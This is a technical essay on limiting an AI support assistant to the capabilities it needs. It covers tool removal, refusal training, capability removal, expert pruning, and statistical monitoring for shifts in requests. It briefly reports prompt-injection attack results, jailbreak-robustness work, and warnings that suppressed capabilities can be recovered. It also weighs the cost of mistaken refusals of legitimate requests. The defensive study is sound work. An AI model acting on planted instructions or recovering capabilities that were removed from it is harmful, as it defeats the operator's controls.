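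Across 325 tasks, PRISM correctly predicted 88.7 percent of the time whether a task would still succeed without one or two of its tools, while predictions based on how often tools were used were correct 66.8 percent of the time. PRISM reduced the average number of tools per role from 45.7 to 9.9, and the success rate fell from 79.4 to 78.2 percent. In 486 attacks that planted malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, the agent carried out a high-risk action in 6.1 percent of cases with the reduced set of tools, compared with 58.2 percent with every tool available. An older method that infers roles from usage records lowered the success rate to 64.2 percent because it removed tools that were rarely used but necessary.

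A company that runs sandbox tests still needs an estimate of its traffic. The tests show whether a task needs a tool, but the company has to supply the tasks, and a tool needed only in January will look unnecessary if the list has no January tasks. Luo and colleagues also caution that their simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so the tests may be too optimistic. The support company could use its traffic estimates to list the tasks, add the rare ones its staff know about, and then test which tools each task needs.

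### Training the model to refuse

Removing an assistant's tools doesn't stop it from writing a script in its reply. The usual remedy is to instruct or train the model to refuse such requests. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM (2024) compared several ways of doing this on small models that are now old. They gave each model examples of tasks to accept and tasks to reject, then tested it on both and on kinds of request in neither set.

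When the permitted tasks were a mix of classification and text generation, a system prompt telling the model to answer only those tasks led it to refuse just 42 percent of the new kinds of request. A method called Circuit Breakers raised this to 79 percent. It trains the model to keep its internal representations of permitted requests unchanged, while pushing those of other requests so far from their original form that the model can't produce a sensible answer. When the permitted tasks were math and programming, the model refused 28 percent with the system prompt and 96 percent with Circuit Breakers.

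Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reply "I cannot answer that," worked best when the examples of requests to reject were diverse. Circuit Breakers did better when the examples were not diverse, and applying one method after the other often kept the advantages of both. The company can train on the code requests it already collected to measure its classifier's recall. But a model trained to refuse only code may still write poems, so the company should also include many other kinds of unwanted requests.

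Mistaken refusals matter more to the removal decision. In the test with classification and text generation, both the system prompt and Circuit Breakers led the model to refuse about 10 percent of permitted requests, though the rate varied a lot between tests. At that rate, the support assistant would turn away 1,000 legitimate requests a month, which would cost $20,000. Current models probably refuse far fewer, but even a rate of 0.1 percent would cost $200, more than the most that removing code itself could cost. The company should measure refusals on its own product questions before it trains the model to refuse anything.

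In the 2025 MIT thesis *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, Hernandez argues that developers can't anticipate every dangerous capability, so they should specify what a model should keep and restrict everything else by default. Hernandez calls this passive scoping and implements it with filters built from sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognizable features. The filters were safer than prompting or a light form of fine-tuning but left room for improvement.

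With passive scoping, the company would not have to list every unwanted capability, but it would need a nearly complete list of the wanted ones, including any missing from its log. If that list is incomplete, the company may switch off something a customer needs. Listing the tasks to reject instead risks leaving something dangerous switched on.

### Weakening the capability inside the model

Training a model to refuse requests for code leaves the ability to write code in its weights. Removing that ability is harder because no single part of the model corresponds to this category of customer messages. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) explain in *SCALPEL* that one component can contribute to several capabilities and that one capability can depend on components in many layers. The components that help the assistant write a script may also help it explain an error message or follow the numbered clauses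 of a contract.

SCALPEL therefore makes small changes throughout the model instead of deleting a component. It adds a low-rank adapter to each weight matrix W:

W_new = W + sBA

where B and A are thin matrices, s is a scaling factor, and the product BA can change the layer's output in only two independent directions. Training adjusts the adapter until the model finds right and wrong answers to the target task about equally likely. For translating "hello" into French, for example, it would no longer prefer "bonjour" to "adios". A penalty on the adapter's effect on ordinary text is meant to protect the model's other abilities.

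Fu and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with five target capabilities that included translation and moral reasoning. They report that it removed the targets while preserving performance on a broader set of 24 capabilities. They were studying where capabilities reside in a model. Before deploying the method, a company would need to add a way for the model to refuse requests that depend on the removed capabilities. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones may still answer confidently, and a customer would be better off with a refusal than with a broken script.

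Rauba and colleagues want to adjust a model's abilities separately for each request. In their Nested Least-Privilege Networks, each selected weight matrix becomes a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, and a setting g determines how many of them the model uses:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each bᵢ is a column of numbers and each aᵢ a row. At the highest setting, the sum approximately reproduces the original matrix. At lower settings, the matrix has a lower rank, so it can produce fewer independent patterns of output. A layer can compute anything at a higher setting that it could compute at a lower one. Cutting pieces from an ordinary model tends to ruin it, so Rauba and colleagues first train the model at both the highest setting and a random lower one in every training step.

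A complete system has a monitor that gathers information about the request, an allocator that chooses the setting g, and an enforcer that applies it. On Pythia-1B, lower settings reduced accuracy at checking whether brackets were balanced, especially on the hardest examples. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, reducing the rank of selected layers lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. At low rank, the relevant information was also much harder to recover from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had lost access to the knowledge rather than just declining to use it.

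One of their allocators starts with a low setting and raises it when the model is uncertain. This keeps the average setting low but requires running the model again on hard requests. It would suit the support company badly, because a request for a complicated script would probably make the model uncertain, and the allocator would then give the model more capability. The company would need a maximum setting for each class of request, which again requires a classifier that can recognize the class.

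The method is easy to reverse because the full model remains available. That is also a weakness, and Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompts or further training might recover the suppressed capabilities. Their models are tiny by current standards, and they tested school subjects with multiple-choice questions, which may be misleading. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with some weights removed scored about 44 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions than when they had to write the answers. Before deploying a weakened model, the company should test it by having it write full replies to real product questions.

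### Pruning experts that the traffic rarely activates

A company that runs a mixture-of-experts model itself can directly measure which parts of the model its traffic uses. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. The company can count how often its traffic activates each expert and remove, or "prune", the least active ones. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes the common method, which is to run sample text through the model, give each expert an importance score and delete those with the lowest scores.

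However, almost no expert is completely idle. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the routing of 500,000 tokens of encyclopedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. In a typical layer, every expert was active at least once on each kind of text, and no layer had more than one idle expert. Keeping the busiest half of the experts would have preserved 88.8 percent of the routing for encyclopedia text and 81.3 percent for code. Traffic with no code requests would therefore probably still activate every expert, including those used most for code.

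Experts do specialize to some extent. In the same study, the 64 busiest experts for code and the 64 busiest for encyclopedia text had only about ten in common, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. But specialization doesn't line up exactly with whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual neurons within the experts. The important neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between samples from the same domain and by 15 to 24 percent between domains. By choosing neurons across all the experts, they could remove a quarter of the neurons and keep 91 to 98 percent of the original performance. Removing a domain's neurons would be more precise than removing whole experts, but it would still affect other domains.

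How often an expert is used is also an imperfect measure of its importance. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) points out that tokens follow paths through many layers, so an expert's importance depends partly on the experts before and after it. *SHAPE* (2026) comes closest to pruning by deployment traffic. It records which combinations of experts handle a particular task, estimates how much each expert contributes, and keeps the best ones within a fixed budget. The support company could apply this method to its log instead of a benchmark task.

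Researchers mostly prune models to save memory, so they treat the loss of a capability as damage. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's ability to write code collapsed when general text was used to choose which experts to remove, especially once half of them were gone. A company that wants its model not to write code would welcome that result, but the same method could damage abilities the company wants to keep. In the paper's own experiment, removing a quarter of the experts on the basis of English text reduced performance in Lithuanian far more than in English.

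Pruning a model based on a sample of its traffic weakens whatever is missing from the sample, whether or not the operator has listed it as a class. A support company that used a mostly English log could unintentionally lose the ability to help its few Lithuanian customers. No published study appears to have pruned a model using real deployment traffic and then checked both that an unused capability was gone and that rare but wanted ones remained. Until one does, pruning is better suited to saving memory than to enforcing least privilege.

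### Should scope come from traffic at all?

A reasonable objection to this approach is that the company should decide what its assistant is for and restrict everything else, whatever customers ask. The restaurant chain whose support agent answered coding questions didn't need a log to know that coding help was outside the agent's purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an agent's authority should come from what a person delegated to it, and that software should check that authority at every tool call. Under this view, how often an action is used doesn't determine whether it is legitimate.

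The objection is right about where authority should come from. But a stated purpose such as "customer support" is vague, and whoever wrote it may not have known what customers need. The company can use traffic to check it:

| | Traffic uses the capability | Traffic doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the stated purpose | Keep it | Find out why before changing anything |
| Outside the stated purpose | Block it, or widen the purpose | Restrict it first |

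If nobody asks for refunds although the stated purpose includes them, customers may not know that the assistant can issue them, or the classifier may be missing the requests. If many customers ask for spreadsheet formulas and the purpose doesn't mention them, the company has to decide whether to offer them. Code falls in the last cell, where purpose and traffic agree, and the ceiling shows that the company can enforce its stated purpose with little disruption. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar distinction for permissions, treating repeated use as evidence that an agent needs a permission, but not that it can safely hold the permission permanently.

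### Observe, warn, restrict, review

Since both the traffic estimate and the stated purpose can be wrong, the company should introduce restrictions in an order that lets it discover mistakes before they do much harm.

During an observation period of a month or more, the system records the requests it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Noyan's architecture has a mode for this, and any filter can work the same way. Staff read the recorded requests and count how many were legitimate. They should also ask colleagues about seasonal uses that the period didn't include.

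**Warn.** The assistant still answers requests for code, but tells the customer that it will soon stop and whom to write to for help. Customers' replies give the company a better estimate of the cost of a refusal than its guess of $20. A warning offers little protection against misuse, though, even if the customer has to click to continue. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests.

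The company starts with the restriction it can undo fastest. It can restore a permission in minutes and reverse an instruction to refuse almost as quickly. Training an adapter like SCALPEL's takes longer, but the company can detach the adapter if it is kept separate from the original weights. Pruning is permanent unless the company has kept a copy of the full model. If withdrawing the code-execution tool already removes most of the expected harm, the company may have no reason to alter the model.

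**Review.** Every restriction should have a review date, preferably before the next busy season. Once the code tool is off, the log of tool calls will contain no uses of it whether or not customers want it, so the company has to count refused requests as well as treat new ones as alarms. Even that count may understate demand, since refused customers may stop asking.

For customers with an occasional need, Parkinson and colleagues propose temporary grants, which they call leases. In their example, an agent's permission to read a resource expires automatically after at most 60 minutes, and its permission to change the resource after at most 20. If an agent needs the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the agent's owner make the grant permanent. If the agent doesn't use a permanent permission during a review period, the system suggests removing that permission.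 The researchers have not yet tested the design, but the support company could adopt the basic idea with a calendar and a list of permissions. For example, a customer facing a court deadline could get a script the same afternoon, and the code tool would be off again by evening.

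## Using unused capabilities as alarms in monitoring

An increase in use is easy to notice when almost nobody used the capability before. If code requests rise from almost none to 1 percent of the support assistant's traffic, then at 333 requests a day there are about three more of them daily. A rise in product questions from 70 to 71 percent would also add about three a day, but it would be hard to notice because their daily number typically varies by about eight.

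### Three code requests in one day

The strict threshold flags about ten messages a month. Suppose that staff read them on the day they arrive and confirm about one a month as a request for code, which is one in 10,000 requests, or about 0.03 a day. If these requests arrive independently, three would arrive on the same day by chance about six times in a million days. Three unread flags on the same day are weaker evidence, because that would happen by chance about once every 200 days.

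If code rises to 1 percent of traffic, the classifier, at 60 percent recall, finds about two code requests a day. An alarm set at three confirmed requests a day then goes off on about a third of days and has a 93 percent chance of going off within a week.

The rule is much worse at detecting small rises. If code rises to only 0.2 percent, the alarm has about a 5 percent chance of going off each week. A second alarm, set at three confirmed requests in a week, would go off in about half of such weeks. It would go off by chance about once in eleven years, so the company can reasonably use both alarms.

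The figure of six in a million assumes that the company knows the usual rate, but it estimated that rate from a single confirmed request. The 95 percent upper limit is 4.7 in 10,000. At that rate, three requests would fall on the same day about once in 1,700 days, almost a hundred times as often as the original figure implies. That may be acceptable for one class, but a company with the same rule for 50 such classes could get a false alarm about every five weeks. Five months of data with one confirmed request a month would lower the upper limit to 2.1 in 10,000, and at that rate a single class would give a false alarm about once in 50 years.

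A single customer who asks for a script and then for two corrections could set off the alarm. To prevent this, the company could require code requests from three different customers. It could add a separate alarm for many code requests from one account, which could mean that someone has connected the assistant to a coding tool.

Even a good alarm would have missed the first visitor who asked the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot for a Python script, but it would have caught the surge that followed. If a tenth of the 3,000 attempts that weekend were requests for code, the support company's classifier would have flagged three of them within about an hour. Where a single code request could do serious harm, one confirmed request should be enough to trigger the alarm.

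### Comparing the classifier's answers over time

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution, and it can be used to monitor all the classes at once. Lipton and colleagues apply such tests to a classifier's answers. They prove that if label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the answers have the same distribution in both sets exactly when the class shares are the same. The company can therefore compare this week's answers with those from an earlier month without estimating any shares or error rates.

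An experiment tried this on two sets of handwritten digit images, with some of the fives removed from one set. When no fives were removed, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When half were removed, it detected the change more reliably than a test on the images themselves, and a better-trained classifier made it more reliable.

For a nearly absent class, this test is less sensitive than the strict threshold. If code rises to 1 percent, the ordinary threshold flags about 67 messages a week instead of 47, and a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would detect that difference in only about half of those weeks. The strict threshold flags about 16 messages instead of 2.

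The test also responds to changes unrelated to class shares, so different answers show that the requests have changed, but not how. Such changes are common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how people's prompts vary over time and between places and groups of users, and studies the effect on performance with 81 trained models.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a similar monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. The monitor compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 mostly harmful ones. The monitor gave an alarm in every run, but 106 runs had no valid alarm because the monitor gave one before the switch or also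 gave one on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came about 40 prompts after the switch on average.

Real changes are usually less abrupt. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, the same monitor needed 20 percent of them to change before it detected 80 percent of cases. A method called CUSUM needed only 4 percent. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed their usual level, subtracts a small allowance each time, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. When 4 percent of prompts changed, detection took about 930 prompts, or nearly three days of the support assistant's traffic.

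Leong also found that the original monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one. The support company should therefore set its alarm levels using traffic from all its main customer groups.

### Estimating shares that keep changing

The company may also want a running estimate of each share. The simplest way is to apply inversion to a moving window of recent traffic. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but less current. Suppose code's share rose to 1 percent a week ago. A 30-day window would give an average estimate of 0.23 percent, with a standard error of 0.16 points. A seven-day window would give an average estimate of 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.33 points, which is much clearer evidence of a rise.

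Methods for continuous estimation are less developed. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that methods for detecting and correcting label shift typically assume a batch of data, while in deployment requests arrive one at a time and the shares may keep changing. Zhang leaves the streaming case to future work. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) proposes an online version of EM, the repeated re-estimation method described earlier, with a Dirichlet prior on the shares.

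In its simplest form, online EM updates the share of class k after each request x:

new share = (1 − η) × old share + η × p(k|x)

Here η sets how quickly the method forgets old requests, and p(k|x) is the probability that the request belongs to class k, given the current shares. The method is poor at detecting the return of an absent class. If code's estimated share is 0.01 percent, even a message flagged at the ordinary threshold has less than a 0.5 percent probability of being code, so it barely changes the estimate.

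Suppose η is 0.001, which gives the method a memory of about three days, and code rises to 1 percent of traffic. If the method used only the answers at the ordinary threshold, its estimate would take more than five weeks to reach half the true share. A stricter threshold, or a prior that keeps the share from becoming too small, would shorten the delay. Inversion's delay is no longer than its window.

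### Tests that allow continuous checking

A company that runs a new test every week, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests can keep that chance at 5 percent no matter how long they run or how often the company checks the results.

Many of them work like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that code has risen to 1 percent of traffic. If it has, a confirmed code request is 60 times as likely as before, so each one multiplies the gambler's money by 60. Every other request multiplies it by 0.994. If code's share hasn't risen, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The company can therefore raise an alarm at $20. A day with two confirmed requests would turn $1 into about $500.

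But a week without any code requests would reduce $1 to about a millionth of a dollar, and after a quiet year the gambler could not recover in any reasonable time. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the money among gamblers who start on different days and hold cash until then. For example, the gambler who starts on day d could get 1/(d(d + 1)) dollars, so that the shares add up to $1 over all days. If code rose to 1 percent of requests after a quiet year, the gambler starting that day would have less than a thousandth of a cent, but would typically reach $20 in about two and a half days. After five quiet years, it would take about three days.

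Their own test bets on how each new score ranks among a fixed set of reference scores, so the user doesn't have to guess the size of the change. They prove that its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period before the change, and that no test with the same lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this growth. On artificial data and corrupted photographs, it detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier tests when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations.

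Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also compare new scores with a fixed reference set. They derive the exact probability of each possible rank for the next score when nothing has changed. With n reference scores, the probability that new score number t has rank j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores with that rank. Betting against these probabilities reached 80 percent detection with 10 to 23 percent fewer observations than an earlier betting test in nine simulated settings.

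They also prove that a small reference set limits detection however long monitoring continues. More traffic doesn't add to what the company knows about how scores looked before. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and all of them rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 reference scores, any test that keeps false alarms to 5 percent for every possible distribution has at most a 26 percent chance of ever detecting the rise. With 1,000, the limit is 94 percent.

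These tests can also be slow if they use the wrong feature of the scores. If code rises to 1 percent of traffic, the average rank moves only from the 50th percentile to about the 50.5th. A test based on average rank would need about 20,000 requests, or two months, to detect that shift. With a large enough reference set, a test that counted only scores above the strict threshold could detect the rise in code in two or three days. Kuang and Xia's false alarm guarantee covers both tests if the company chooses the feature in advance.

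An inaccurate baseline can undermine the guarantee. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that combines small batches of labeled data with larger unlabeled ones. Under label shift, the test is valid even if its predictions are inaccurate, but an error in the assumed baseline can raise the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the data distributions expected under the assumed and true baselines.

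The same bound applies to the simple gambler. If the company assumes one confirmed request in 10,000 and the true rate is 4.7 in 10,000, the distance after a month is 0.77, so the 5 percent limit could be as high as 82 percent. To be safe, the company can use 4.7 in 10,000 as the baseline. Each confirmed request then multiplies the gambler's money by about 13 instead of 60, and detection after a quiet year takes about four and a half days instead of two and a half.

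### Finding out what caused an alarm

An alarm may mean that customers have started asking for code, but within-class drift, a changed classifier or an unlisted class can also cause one. The company can usually distinguish these causes with three checks:

| Cause | Flagged messages | Old classifier on the new messages | Fit to the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| More code requests | Mostly code requests | Flags them too | Good |
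| Within-class drift | For example, product questions with pasted code | Flags them too | Poor |
| Changed classifier | Mostly ordinary requests | Flags few of them | Good once the company remeasures the error rates |
| Unlisted class | For example, requests for spreadsheet formulas | Flags them too | Poor |

Reading the flagged messages is the best first step. Dobi and colleagues report that after an alert at Pinterest, staff relabel the same sample and have experts review the items that most influenced the estimate.

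The second check requires a copy of the old classifier. If an outside provider has replaced it, the company can instead run the new version on messages saved from an earlier month. If the new version flags many more of them than the old one did, the classifier has changed.

For the third check, Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting each class in the reference set to match its estimated share of live traffic. The company then compares the average features of these weighted requests, such as their embeddings, with the average for live traffic. If label shift roughly holds, the two averages should differ by no more than sampling error, though a close match doesn't prove that it holds. This check could reveal the pasted snippets that inversion counted as code requests.

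If an alarm came from unread answers, the company can use the test in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* to check whether new labels support a particular explanation. Suppose it decides in advance to test whether code requests have risen to 1 percent of traffic. If they have, about 86 percent of messages flagged at the strict threshold should be code requests, compared with about 10 percent before. Each new flagged message that is a code request multiplies the evidence by about 8.6, and each one that isn't multiplies it by about 0.16. Two code requests in a row bring the evidence to about 74, above the 20 needed for a 5 percent test.

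The messages must have arrived after the alarm, because the company can't use the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it. A positive result is evidence of a rise but doesn't measure its size. The paper tested the method only on simulated regression problems, so its performance on requests is unknown.

### Requests that trigger no alarm

An unlisted capability may not trigger any alarm. If customers began asking for legal advice about their contracts, the classifier might label all of these requests as document summaries. The code alarm would not go off, and summaries would appear slightly more popular.

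The company should therefore also cluster the requests that the classifier labels with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest, since some high-confidence labels may be wrong. Clustering all 10,000 of a month's messages would cost about $5 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues report for Clio. A new kind of request that made up 0.22 percent of messages would have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least 15 times. Clustering could still merge it with something similar, so someone should read the summaries of new or fast-growing groups.

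Like the estimates of share, the alarm can miss requests worded to look ordinary. Records of tool calls are a useful second source because they show what the assistant did, regardless of the request's wording.

### Demand after a restriction

Once the company blocks code, it should keep running the classifier and log every refused request with its date, class and customer account, because these requests still show demand.

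Refusals also change what people ask for. At first they can make demand look larger, because customers may reword a request and try again. Counting customers instead of requests avoids most of this overcounting. Later, as customers give up, demand can look smaller than it is. If ten customers who each used to ask for two scripts a month ask once more and then stop, the log will contain 20 requests in the month before the restriction, ten in the month after and none after that.

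No published study appears to have measured how many users of an AI assistant stop asking after a refusal. The company can get some idea from new customers, who haven't yet had a refusal. If 2 percent of new customers asked for code in their first month both before and after the restriction, demand probably hasn't fallen. With 50 new customers a month, however, 2 percent is only about one person a month, so it could take a year or more to notice even a large change. Asking customers directly, especially those whose requests the assistant refused, would be faster.

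The company should also set a new baseline for the alarm after imposing the restriction, because refusals may reduce the usual number of code requests. If it later lifts the restriction, code requests will probably rise as customers discover that they can ask for scripts again, so it should read the flagged requests before treating the rise as misuse.
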